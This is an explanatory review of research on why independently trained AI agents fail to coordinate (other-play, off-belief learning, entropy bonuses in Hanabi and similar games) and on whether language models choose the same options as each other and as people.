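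## Why do agents trained together fail with unfamiliar partners?

Programs can learn a cooperative game by playing it together many times. They develop conventions as they learn, and they often fail when paired with a partner that has learned different ones.

### Learning from a shared reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually chooses the more rewarding actions more often. Its policy is the rule that sets the probability of each possible next action, based on everything it has seen and done so far.

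Much of the research on coordination uses games in which all players receive the same reward but each sees only part of the situation. Computer scientists call these decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes (Dec-POMDPs). In the card game Hanabi, for example, players share a score, but each sees the other players' cards and not their own.

Designers usually train agents for these games by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, an optimal strategy does at least as well, on average, against an unfamiliar opponent as against a copy of itself, but in a cooperative game an unfamiliar partner can ruin the result. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives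 the example of robots that avoid collisions by swerving left or right. Two robots that train together settle on the same side, but chance determines which side, so robots from separate training runs crash half the time.

Researchers measure this problem by swapping partners. Suppose one training run produces agents A₁ and A₂ for the two roles in a game, and another run produces B₁ and B₂. If *J* is the average reward that a pair earns, then

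self-play score of the first pair = *J*(A₁, A₂),

cross-play score = ½[*J*(A₁, B₂) + *J*(B₁, A₂)].

If the robots earn 1 for passing safely and 0 for crashing, their self-play score is 1 and their average cross-play score is 0.5. Zero-shot coordination means doing well with an independently trained partner at the first meeting. The designers may agree on a training method beforehand, but not on what their agents will do.

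### Relabelling the game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. They earn 1 point if they both pull the same one of the first nine levers, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers.

Self-play agents settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1 for a match, because the tenth pays only 0.9. Agents from another run will probably have settled on a different one, since nothing in the game distinguishes the nine. Two strangers who choose among them at random match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. If both pull the tenth lever, they earn 0.9 every time. Like Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics's $5 object, the tenth lever pays less but is useful because both players can identify it.

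Other-play, Hu and colleagues' training method, leads agents to choose this lever. The designer first lists the game's symmetries, the relabellings that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. Any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the tenth is not. A symmetry may have to relabel an agent's observations and actions at the same time. For example, if a robot is crossing a room to a goal in the middle, flipping the map top to bottom changes nothing as long as the actions "up" and "down" are also swapped.

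Before each practice game, other-play picks a symmetry at random for each agent and relabels that agent's view of the game. An agent that always pulls "lever 3" will then usually find that its partner's lever 3 is a different lever. In symbols, other-play looks for policies π₁ and π₂ that maximise

the average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ,

where φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after relabelling. Self-play maximises *J*(π₁, π₂), without any relabelling.

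| Plan | Value in self-play | Value in other-play |
|---|---|---|
| Both pull the same one of the nine levers | 1 | 0.11 |
| Both pull the tenth lever | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Across 30 training runs, other-play agents learned to pull the tenth lever and scored as well with agents from other runs as with their own partners. Self-play agents earned the full point with their own partners but failed with agents from other runs. With an unfamiliar partner, the tenth lever would remain the better choice as long as it paid more than one-ninth of a point.

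Other-play trains agents under standard game theory's rule that choices cannot depend on labels. Its agents could learn to meet at Grand Central only if the rules or rewards distinguished the station from other meeting places. Hu and colleagues deliberately exclude Schelling's kind of focal point because it depends on a context that separately built agents may not share.

### Learning to play Hanabi

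In Hanabi, players try to build a stack of cards in numerical order for each of five colours, for at most 25 points. A player can use a turn to tell a partner which of the partner's cards have a certain colour or number. Three cards played out of order end the game. The colours can be relabelled in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways without changing the game.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the network design and the random starting point. They built on a strong self-play method and also trained some agents to predict whether each of their own cards was ready to play.

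| Training method | Score with own partner | Score with other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The plain self-play agents played almost perfectly with their own partners and scored almost nothing with others. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Other-play prevents codes that depend on a particular colour. Card prediction helped slightly more than other-play, apparently because it encouraged agents to act on what they knew about their cards.

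Relabelling the colours doesn't eliminate every private code. The other-play agent that did worst with others used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This code works equally well however the colours are relabelled, so other-play gives agents no reason to avoid it.

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. In 20 comparisons of games with the same deck of cards, the other-play agent did better in 15 and tied in two. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents from other runs of the same program, so a good cross-play score doesn't guarantee that people will score well with an agent.

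### Repeat or switch?

Treutlein and colleagues formalised the idea of coordinating without labels as a problem they call label-free coordination. Several designers receive the same game, each with the labels shuffled differently. They all train agents by one agreed method, then each sends one agent to play with the others' agents. The best method is the one whose agents get the highest average reward.

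Hu and colleagues argued that other-play solves this problem. Treutlein and colleagues proved that it may not, because several policies can be equally good under other-play and still coordinate poorly when paired with each other. Their example is a game with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players earn 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each player sees which lever the other pulled.

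As in Haller and Crawford's game with two options, the players can do no better than chance until they have matched once, and here that means earning 0 on average. After a match in the first round, which happens half the time, they can both repeat their choice or both switch levers. Either plan then earns 1 for certain in the second round, so each has a total value of 0.5, the most any policy can earn under other-play.

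| | Partner repeats after a match | Partner switches after a match |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeat after a match** | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Switch after a match** | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Other-play relabels the levers once per game, so in the second round agents can still distinguish the lever they both pulled from the one neither pulled. They can coordinate by both repeating their choice or both switching, and other-play doesn't determine which. Goyal and Janssen had found the same difficulty with precedents. When Treutlein and colleagues trained agents on this game, about half learned to repeat and half to switch. An agent paired with a random partner from this population would earn about 0 on average, no more than by guessing.

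Their solution is to add a tie-breaking rule. Each designer trains many policies with other-play, scores them all with the same formula and keeps the highest-scoring one. The researchers' formula was a neural network with the same random weights for every designer. Before scoring a game, the researchers rewrote its record so that the first lever pulled became 0 and the next new one became 1, which kept the original labels from affecting the score. They proved that this method is optimal for label-free coordination, and with 32 policies to choose from, their agents came close to the best possible cross-play score.

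Treutlein and colleagues nevertheless find their own solution unsatisfactory. An arbitrary formula is a convention, and designers who can agree on one are no longer preparing their agents to meet strangers. A preference for simple plans would be a less arbitrary way to choose repeating over switching. But in another of their games, other-play picks one player, seemingly arbitrarily, to switch after a mismatch. They would prefer both players to randomise, but no optimal solution to the label-free problem does this. They propose letting designers share general ideas about training but not code, settings or random numbers, though they admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

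Independent designers might also write different programs from the same idea. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters for other-play in Yokai, another cooperative game. They trained 22 versions of the program, which differed in details such as network design and learning schedule, and kept the 11 whose agents played well enough with their own partners. Agents from the same version scored 4.89 together on average, and agents from different versions scored 4.85. The small difference supports the practice of changing only the random starting point between runs, but one team wrote all the versions, and separate teams' programs would probably differ more.

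### Codes that only their inventors can read

The private codes in Hanabi are learned signals, like those of Skyrms's players in a Lewis signalling game. A player outside the training run has no way to know what the codes mean. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) isolates this problem in a small game. The payoffs here come from *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025).

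Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. She can switch a light on or off without losing points, give up 3 points to show Bob the pet, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob can then guess the pet, which gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess and gain 1. Alice and Bob share one score.

| | Bob reads "on" as cat | Bob reads "on" as dog |
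|---|---|---|
| **Alice uses "on" for cat** | 10 | −10 |
| **Alice uses "on" for dog** | −10 | 10 |
| **Alice shows the pet** | 7 | 7 |

Agents trained together through self-play learn one of the two codes and earn 10. If half of all training runs produce each code, agents from different runs average 0, because they earn 10 when their codes match and lose 10 when they don't. An agent that shows its partner the pet instead earns 7 with any partner who guesses the animal he sees.

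A researcher can test whether Alice and Bob communicate through the light by checking whether Alice's signal depends on the pet and whether Bob's choice depends on the signal. Both checks are needed, because an agent can pass one and fail the other. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, gave a similar game to language models. In Alice's role, Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so its signal carried no information. In Bob's role, it still guessed "cat" when the light was on and "dog" when it was off. Hu and colleagues (2020) used a version of the second check on Hanabi agents, recording how often each action followed each hint. These frequencies were very different for agents that played badly together.

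Off-belief learning prevents private codes by changing how agents interpret what has already happened. In its basic version, an agent assumes that all past actions were random, but that everyone will act sensibly from now on. In the pet game this works as follows:

1. Bob sees the light. A random Alice would turn it on equally often for cats and dogs, so it tells him nothing. Guessing earns 0 on average, and he declines to guess for 1 point.
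2. If Alice shows him the pet, he can see what it is, whatever he believes about her reasons. He guesses correctly.
3. Alice expects Bob to behave this way. Signalling earns 1, ending the game earns 1, and showing the pet earns 10 − 3 = 7. She shows him the pet.

A level-1 player in a level-k model would do worse here. If level 0 is random, a level-1 Alice also expects Bob's *next* choice to be random. She would expect to lose 2.67 points on average by showing him the pet, so she would end the game.

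*Off-Belief Learning* proves that its method has exactly one solution once the designer fixes the starting assumption about past actions and how much randomness the new policy keeps. Separate runs should therefore produce compatible agents, and the designer doesn't need to list any symmetries. Agents trained this way scored 20.92 in Hanabi without using any conventions. If a partner points out a green card, the agent learns its color but doesn't infer that it is ready to play.

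Designers can repeat the process to add such inferences in a controlled way. Second-level agents interpret past actions as if first-level agents had chosen them, rather than as random. If an agent's partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent can then infer that the partner saw a reason to avoid it.

Another way to make a code guessable is to penalise one signal more than the other. Suppose that in the pet game turning the light on loses 1 point, and 80 per cent of the pets are cats. Using "on" for dogs then earns 10 − 0.2 = 9.8 points on average, while using it for cats earns 10 − 0.8 = 9.2. Two strangers could each work out that the first code is better. This requires both the penalty and the unequal numbers, because both codes would earn 9.5 if cats and dogs were equally common, and 10 if there were no penalty.

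Alice and Bob share every point, so Alice never gains by misleading Bob in any version of this game. If their interests differed, a code they both understood would not be enough, because the listener would also face Crawford and Sobel's problem of how much to believe.

### Training with unpredictable partners

Many researchers designed special methods to stop agents from forming private codes. Forkel and colleagues found that a standard method could do the same in Hanabi if they changed one setting. Reinforcement learning agents often receive a small bonus for acting unpredictably, so that they keep trying new actions. Forkel and colleagues made this bonus much larger than usual during training. After training, they removed the randomness by having each agent always take its most probable action.

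They explain the effect with a game in which both players choose one of three options and receive the same payoff:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **B** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play agents settle on A or B depending on chance events early in training, and lose 2 points when they meet an agent that settled on the other. Against a partner that chooses at random, A and B each earn one-third of a point on average, while C earns 1. A large bonus keeps partners unpredictable enough that neither A nor B gains an advantage, and the agents learn C in every run.

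Forkel and colleagues proved that above some level of the bonus, training always leads to the same policy, which treats symmetric options alike. The proof covers an idealised form of learning, without neural networks or sampling errors. The results in Hanabi were close to its prediction.

| Training method | Two players: own partner | Two players: new partner | Five players: own partners | Five players: new partners |
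|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small bonus | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.09 | 0.32 |
| Large bonus | 24.48 | 24.45 | 23.32 | 21.27 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.35 | 24.30 | – | – |

With two players, the large bonus barely lowered the agents' scores with their own partners and let them play equally well with new ones. These scores aren't strictly comparable with those from 2020, because Hu and colleagues also varied the network design. Even so, much of the earlier failure in Hanabi seems to have come from how researchers set up self-play.

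The method can also prevent useful coordination. If the penalty for showing Bob the pet is 8 points instead of 3, showing it still earns 2 points, more than the 1 point Alice gets by ending the game. But a bonus large enough to prevent private codes also makes Bob so erratic during training that Alice can't rely on him to guess the pet correctly, and she learns to end the game instead. In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that agents could no longer learn to play well.

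### Finding a cue during play

All these methods stop agents from relying on arbitrary differences, but sometimes the options differ in no other way, and players need some way to choose one. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, built a card game to show this. Two agents have seven steps to consider five cards before trying to pick the same one, but each sees the cards in a different order and in different colours. Other-play agents matched no more often than chance, even with their own training partners. Ordinary self-play agents matched reliably with their training partners when both saw the same layout, but only at chance with other partners.

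People in this position could look at a card and check whether the other person was looking at it too. Benintendi and colleagues gave their agents a similar ability by showing each one which parts of an image its partner's neural network had just weighted most. They translated this information into the receiver's layout, so that both agents' attention referred to the same cards. They also trained each agent to attend to the objects its partner would attend to next.

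These agents picked the same card 87 per cent of the time with their own partners and 82 per cent with new ones. Unlike the other-play agents, they could see their partners' attention, so the comparison is uneven. Even with this information, agents did no better than chance without the training to attend to relevant objects, and without other-play's relabelling they again formed private codes and failed with new partners.

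Benintendi and colleagues also tested a game in which two agents must collect each apple together. Their agents scored 0.45 with new partners, almost the same as with their training partners, while ordinary self-play agents scored 0.23 with new partners. The advantage was less clear in a cooking game where the agents could see little of each other's surroundings. Their agents scored 132 with new partners, against 117 for other-play and 125 for a large unpredictability bonus, but the last two scores varied so much between runs that the differences may be due to chance. The method needs a program that identifies the relevant objects during training. Nobody has yet tested its agents with people.

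An agent can also learn to recognise a partner's convention and adapt to it. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Hammond, Craggs and colleagues, 2024) uses relabelling to expose an agent to more conventions, whereas other-play uses it to make agents avoid arbitrary ones. If the training partners all stop at red lights, for example, swapping the colours gives the agent practice with drivers who stop at green. In a two-round game with ten levers, relabelling only five training partners helped an agent follow the choices of new ones. In Hanabi, relabelling raised scores with new partners by up to 17 per cent.

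When the partners are people, designers can also use records of how people play. Hu and colleagues' 2020 paper describes two earlier approaches. In one, researchers use a small sample of a group's behaviour to steer self-play towards the group's existing convention. In the other, they train a model of human players and then train an agent to respond to it. Both approaches can capture conventions that can't be worked out from the rules, such as which side of the road people drive on. However, an agent that learned from drivers in one country might need new records for another.

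### When meaning competes with payoffs

Other-play treats the words "cat" and "dog" as interchangeable, although a person playing the pet game could use a picture of a cat as a signal and expect a stranger to understand it. Hayler and colleagues tested language models on Hint-Guess, a game in which players do best by using such relations between what they see and what they can choose. People can solve it with familiar reasoning, such as assuming that a new name belongs to the thing that doesn't have one yet. Models that chose each move from a written description did about as well as people and used the same strategies. Programs that models wrote to play the game did poorly, and relied on alphabetical order or position instead of meaning.

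A description helps players only if they read it the same way. In the pet game, a light has no natural connection with either animal, but models treated their own choice of code as natural. Gemini 3 Pro used "on" for cat because it paired the first action with the first animal. GPT-5.2 read "on" as dog because it took the light to be a warning. Programs written by models also disagreed. Some paired the two lists alphabetically, while others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, which reversed the code. Alphabetical order would also fail if one program used English and the other German, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

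Labels can even prevent players from coordinating in a game they could solve using payoffs alone. Hayler and colleagues offered a choice between a lever that paid 1.01, slightly more than the others, and one marked with a big red arrow. Both stand out, so players must agree on which kind of cue to follow. Programs written by Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while those written by Gemini 3 Pro chose the higher payoff. An other-play agent would avoid this problem because it ignores the arrow.

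Hayler and colleagues tried a remedy similar to Treutlein and colleagues' proposal that designers should share only general ideas. They added a short principle to every agent's instructions, telling it not to rely on a convention that it could replace with an equivalent one. In the pet game, agents that chose each move themselves consistently paid to show the pet when given this principle. It also reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. Newer models don't necessarily need the principle less, since GPT-5.6 Sol showed the pet far less often than GPT-5.2. But in games where agents could have established a convention as they played, the principle made them keep choosing the safe option.

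## Do language models choose the same options as each other and as people?

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might favour the options that people find obvious. They could then coordinate without the special training that stops reinforcement learning agents from forming private codes. In two studies from 2026, models and people answered the same questions. The models agreed with each other very often, but frequently on an option that most people didn't choose.

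### Picking, matching and differing

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* extends the design that Mehta and colleagues used in 1994. Ballestero and colleagues wrote 12 open questions, which asked for answers such as a city, a flower or a positive number, and posed each in three versions. In the picking version, any valid answer would do. In the matching version, two players won only if they gave the same answer, and in the differing version they won only if their answers differed.

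The researchers recruited 301 people in the United States, showed each person one version, and offered a $1 bonus for success. They also asked each of 16 language models every version of every question 50 times, in separate conversations with no shared memory. The table shows agreement rates averaged over the 12 questions. In the last column, lower is better.

| Players | Picking | Matching | Differing |
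|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two copies of the same model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

Algorithmic monoculture means that AI systems make similar choices. Ballestero and colleagues call it primary monoculture when the systems have no incentive to agree, as in the picking column, and strategic monoculture when the systems make their choices more or less similar in response to incentives. The distinction is like the one between primary salience and the other kinds of salience in people. On average, the models showed both kinds of monoculture.

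Individual models varied greatly in how they responded to the incentives. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 61 per cent of the time when they simply picked, 85 per cent when they had to match and 12 per cent when they had to differ. Gemma 3 27B barely responded, with rates of 92, 92 and 93 per cent. Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Phi-4 agreed with their copies less when they had to match than when they simply picked. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate fell the most, from 89 to 79 per cent.

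A difference in wording may have contributed to these drops. The matching and differing instructions told models to think thoroughly before answering, but the picking instructions did not. A model that thinks longer may consider several plausible answers and settle on different ones in different conversations. The instruction to think can't explain the overall pattern, though, because it appeared in both the matching and differing versions, and agreement rose in one and fell in the other.

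### Do the models' favourites match people's?

Many models changed their answers when they were rewarded for matching. The number 1 made up 5.8 per cent of the models' answers when they were just picking and 78.8 per cent when they were trying to match. The letter E, the most common letter in English text, rose from 7.8 to 50.1 per cent. People also chose 1 more often when trying to match, up from 8.6 to 22 per cent, but their most common answer in both versions was 2.

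High agreement among models therefore doesn't guarantee that they will match people. The table gives rough estimates of how often a person and a model would match if each gave their usual answers. It covers seven of the questions and treats the 16 models as one group. Each estimate is the share of people who gave an answer times the share of models that gave it, added up over the five most common answers. The true rates are slightly higher because less common answers are left out.

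| Question | People's favourite | Models' favourite | Two people match | Two models match | A person and a model match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | Rose | Rose | 71% | 88% | 79% |
| Colour | Blue | Blue | 45% | 70% | 54% |
| Food | Pizza | Pizza | 21% | 59% | 34% |
| City | New York | Paris | 31% | 37% | 26% |
| Shape | Square | Circle | 34% | 45% | 27% |
| Car maker | Ford | Toyota | 30% | 96% | 23% |
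| Disease | Cancer | Influenza | 29% | 20% | 12% |

A person would do better with a model than with another person when people and models have the same favourite, because the model chooses it more reliably, but would do better with another person when the favourites differ. The models' success with each other can be misleading, as in the question about car makers, where they almost always match each other but match people less often than people match each other.

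Some of the difference comes from circumstances that the people shared. They took part in late November 2025, and 36 per cent of those trying to match on a month chose November, while the models most often chose January. The date was probably a cue for people, much as Norwich was for students there.

The estimates come from tests that told models their partner was another language model, and models might answer differently if told the partner was a person. In a separate test, Ballestero and colleagues found that telling models this made almost no difference to how often copies of the same model agreed with each other, but the copies could have agreed on different answers than before.

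### Why copies find it hard to differ

A model that always gives the same answer will always match its copy. To differ reliably, copies have to spread their answers widely. For example, a player who chooses one of the 12 months at random will differ from any partner 11 times out of 12.

Most models chose an obscure answer to differ from their partner, but copies of the same model often chose the same one. When models had to name a letter that their partner wouldn't, 33 per cent of their answers were Q. September made up 30 per cent of the months and teal 27 per cent of the colours. People spread their answers much more evenly, and no letter made up more than about 7 per cent of them.

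The models had plenty of other answers available. Ballestero and colleagues asked each model to list 100 valid answers, or all of them if there were fewer, and then choose one at random from its list. Copies agreed 12 per cent of the time, down from 27 per cent when they had to work out for themselves how to give different answers. That rate is still three times the rate for people, partly because models don't choose very randomly even when asked to.

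The researchers tried several other ways to change how often models agree:

- **Randomness.** A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. At the lowest setting, copies agreed significantly more often in all three versions, which helped them match but made it harder to differ. The highest setting had the opposite effect, but the change was not statistically significant.
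- **Partner identity.** Telling models that they faced an identical copy changed the average agreement rates by only about two percentage points. It did help models without built-in reasoning to differ.
- **Personas.** The researchers gave models the age, sex, occupation and other characteristics of people in the experiment. Copies then behaved somewhat more like people, but were still much worse at differing. Across all pairs of models, personas made matching harder without making differing easier.

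Even at the extreme temperatures, models remained better than people at matching and worse at differing.

### Choosing from a list

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon and colleagues used the questions from Bardsley and colleagues' experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, where people chose from short lists. The models did the same three tasks as the people: picking, guessing and coordinating. The researchers asked each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

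The study tested more than 20 models, but its main comparison pools the answers of seven models from three families. When picking, these models agreed with each other more often than people did. They remained competitive with people in Amsterdam when guessing and coordinating, but people did clearly better in Nottingham.

Models coordinated better when the researchers combined only models from the same family. The table shows agreement rates, normalised so that random choice gives 1.

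| City and task | People | Three Llama models | Two Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, picking | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guessing | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinating | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, picking | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guessing | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinating | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

In Nottingham, people's lead over models in guessing and coordinating is clearest when the models come from different families. Aharon and colleagues write that people also outperformed models from a single family, but their averages don't fully support this, because the Llama models scored higher than people on both tasks and the Qwen models scored higher on guessing.

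Answers to individual questions show why mixed models struggled there. One list offered Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. People trying to coordinate overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while models mostly split between two options. On another list, people chose winning money over champagne, chocolate, a trophy or nothing, while models most often chose chocolate. People reached a normalised rate of 4.33 out of 5, compared with 2.71 for models.

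The researchers had GPT-5.2 sort the answers by four rules from earlier work by Kraus and her colleagues: uniqueness, its complement, centrality and extremeness. In Nottingham, people's choices fitted several of the rules, while GPT-oss-120B mostly chose central options. It isn't always obvious which words in a list are central, so this result depends on how GPT-5.2 applied the rule.

Aharon and colleagues set two GPT-oss models to low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that more reasoning did not consistently improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list. The researchers had shuffled the list, so the two players could not rely on seeing the same option first.

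### Can a prompt make models choose like people?

The researchers tried three kinds of extra advice. The first recommended choosing an option very different from the others, the second described the four rules, and the third told the model to choose as somebody from the relevant city would. In the guessing and coordinating tasks, the third prompt also gave the model a human partner from that city.

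Only the advice about culture clearly improved agreement among the mixed models, which then matched or exceeded people's scores in both cities. For the days of the week, this advice led models to choose Saturday night almost every time. It probably improved agreement partly by narrowing the range of answers, since it also made models agree more when they were just picking.

The advice about culture could also lead models away from people's choices. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people who had to guess a partner's choice most often said 2000. GPT-oss-120B, at high reasoning effort and with the prompt about Nottingham, often chose 1978 because the local football club, Nottingham Forest, won the league that year. It chose red from a list of colours because that is the club's colour.

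Advice to choose the most distinctive option had a similar problem. On a list of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people coordinated on Florida with a normalised rate of 2.88. Models given this advice reached 2.86, but by choosing Ontario, the only Canadian option. A person paired with one of these models would usually have failed to match it.

Aharon and colleagues ran a better test, comparing the agreement rate among people's answers with the rate in a mixed sample of answers from people and GPT-oss-120B. The table shows how much adding the model's answers changed the normalised agreement rate in the coordination task.

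| Advice to the model | Amsterdam | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.54 | −0.87 |
| Choose the most different option | +0.01 | −1.04 |
| Use the four rules | −0.06 | −0.66 |
| Choose as a local person would | −0.09 | −0.49 |

Without advice, adding the model made the group coordinate worse in both cities. Advice about culture removed most of the loss in Amsterdam but less than half of it in Nottingham. These figures probably understate how badly people and models matched each other, because only about half the pairs in a mixed sample contain a person and a model. If the model agreed with its copies as often as people agreed with each other, the loss for these mixed pairs would be twice the loss for the whole group.

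### Why the two studies disagree

Ballestero and colleagues found that models matched each other far more often than people did, whereas Aharon and colleagues found that a mixed group of models matched less often than people in Nottingham. One reason is that copies of one model and closely related models share more habits than models from different companies. But pairs of different models also matched more often than people on the open questions (53 per cent against 31 per cent), so mixing models doesn't explain the whole difference between the two studies.

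The form of the question also affects which options models choose. An open question lets models give the answer that comes most readily, such as Toyota or a rose. A fixed list may leave out that answer and offer several options that stand out for different reasons, such as Florida for its fame and Ontario for being in Canada. The order of a list also biases models towards the first item. Ballestero and colleagues used open questions partly to avoid this bias.

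The Nottingham participants also knew that their partners were in the same city, while the Americans could have been anywhere in the country. Short lists alone probably don't explain why people did so well in Nottingham, because Hargreaves Heap and colleagues found that lists didn't generally help people match.

### Dividing discs with a person

Both sets of questions either reward players equally for any match or reward both players more for the same match. To test models where interests conflict, Aharon and colleagues used Mizrahi and colleagues' version of the bargaining table, in which each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. They paired GPT-oss models with recorded choices from people. The results table shows total points when different players took the blue side.

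| Blue player | Blue's points | Human partner's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| GPT-oss | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |
| Program that gives each disc to the nearer player | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| Program trained to maximise its own points | 36.1 | 16.0 | 52.1 |
| Program that claims every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |

The model earned more than people in the same position, and its partners did better too. Its results were close to those of the simple rule based on distance, which suggests nearness may have guided its choices as well. The trained program earned more for itself, but its partners did much worse.

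Model size affected the human partners' scores more than the models' own. With no extra advice, the partners averaged 18.8 points with the smaller GPT-oss-20B and 32.0 with GPT-oss-120B, while each model earned about 28.5. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff slightly lowered their scores, and more reasoning did not reliably improve them.

### Looking for missing hikers

A search team and a lost hiker who wants to be found face a problem like that of Schelling's couple in the department store. Aharon and colleagues tested language models on a related task, using records of 65 hikers who went missing. A model saw a map centred on the place where the search began and had to predict where searchers found the hiker. The researchers compared a plain prompt with four that directed attention to human movement and prominent terrain features.

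The best of the four reduced the average error by only 11 metres over all 65 cases. It helped more when the hiker had ended up near a prominent feature, such as a trail junction or the shore of a lake. GPT-5.5 classified 36 cases this way, and for these the average error fell from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified 19 this way, and the error fell from 3,086 to 2,882 metres.

Both models sorted the cases using maps that showed where the hiker had been, so a search team could not use this method to decide when to trust the prompt. In the remaining cases, prompts about prominent features usually made the predictions worse. The records don't show whether the hikers were trying to meet their rescuers, so the experiment tests whether models can predict where people go and offers only indirect evidence about coordination.

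### Shared habits or reasoning about a partner?

Two models may give the same answer because each predicted the other's choice, or because they learned the same habits from similar text. An informal experiment on the forum LessWrong, *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, shows why it is hard to tell which. It gave 75 prompts to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, and awarded each model a point for every other model with exactly the same answer. Pairs of models matched 43 per cent of the time. All five chose 7 when asked for a number between 1 and 10, and "pond" when asked for a minor lake.

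A reader of *Can LLMs Coordinate?* objected in the comments that the models were repeating common patterns rather than thinking about each other. In response, the author pointed to Claude's written reasoning, which described the task as a coordination game and looked for a "Schelling point". But the author agreed that a comparison with models that weren't trying to match would be useful.

In Ballestero and colleagues' picking version, which used different questions, the models had no reason to agree, but 7 was still their most common number. The five models' agreement on 7 could therefore come entirely from a tendency to pick that number.

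Models agreed more often than people mostly because their choices were already more alike without an incentive to match. Copies of the same model agreed 44 percentage points more often than people when picking and 41 points more often when matching. For different models, the gap was 23 points when picking and 22 when matching. The incentive raised agreement by 14 to 17 points in every group. Copies had less room to improve, which slightly biases this comparison against them.

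The incentive still changed the models' answers. Most switched to 1, whereas a model that only followed its habits would have kept choosing 7. Models, like people, rarely favour 1, but it is an easy number to identify. The switch from other letters to E has a similar explanation.

Ballestero and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify the reasoning that models wrote before answering. When picking, models usually gave no strategic reason or wrote that they chose the first thing that came to mind. When matching, they mostly wrote about what would occur to the other player or be obvious to anyone trying to coordinate. When differing, they mostly looked for something obscure.

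The share of answers with written strategic reasoning about matching rose by 68 percentage points, while agreement between copies rose by only 14. Telling models that their partner was a copy made them write much more about options that would be obvious in a coordination problem, but barely affected how often they matched. Models can evidently describe the right strategy without getting much better at using it. The written reasoning may leave out part of what determines a model's answer, and some models provided only a summary of it.

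Habit and reasoning are hard to separate completely. A model may choose 1 because it has worked out that 1 is unique, or because it has read about people choosing 1 in coordination games. In either case, the model would change its answer when rewarded for matching. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to use options that nobody has written about in this context, and check that models rewarded for matching chose an option they seldom picked otherwise.

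### Do newer models do better?

Ballestero and colleagues collected their data in November 2025 from models such as GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Aharon and colleagues' main results come from Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss models released in 2024 and 2025, although they also tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models have replaced most of these models, so the exact agreement rates may be out of date.

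*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. Each model played a single round against a copy of itself and knew it was doing so. The researchers rotated the labels of the options so that a preference for the first one wouldn't look like coordination. They scored each game from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy.

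Gemini 3.5 Flash got a perfect score in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four types, including games where players had to choose the same option and games where they had to choose different ones. It scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the battle of the sexes, the prisoner's dilemma and a game about contributing to a shared benefit. Smaller open-weight models often did well when they had to match, but several scored below −0.5 when they had to differ.

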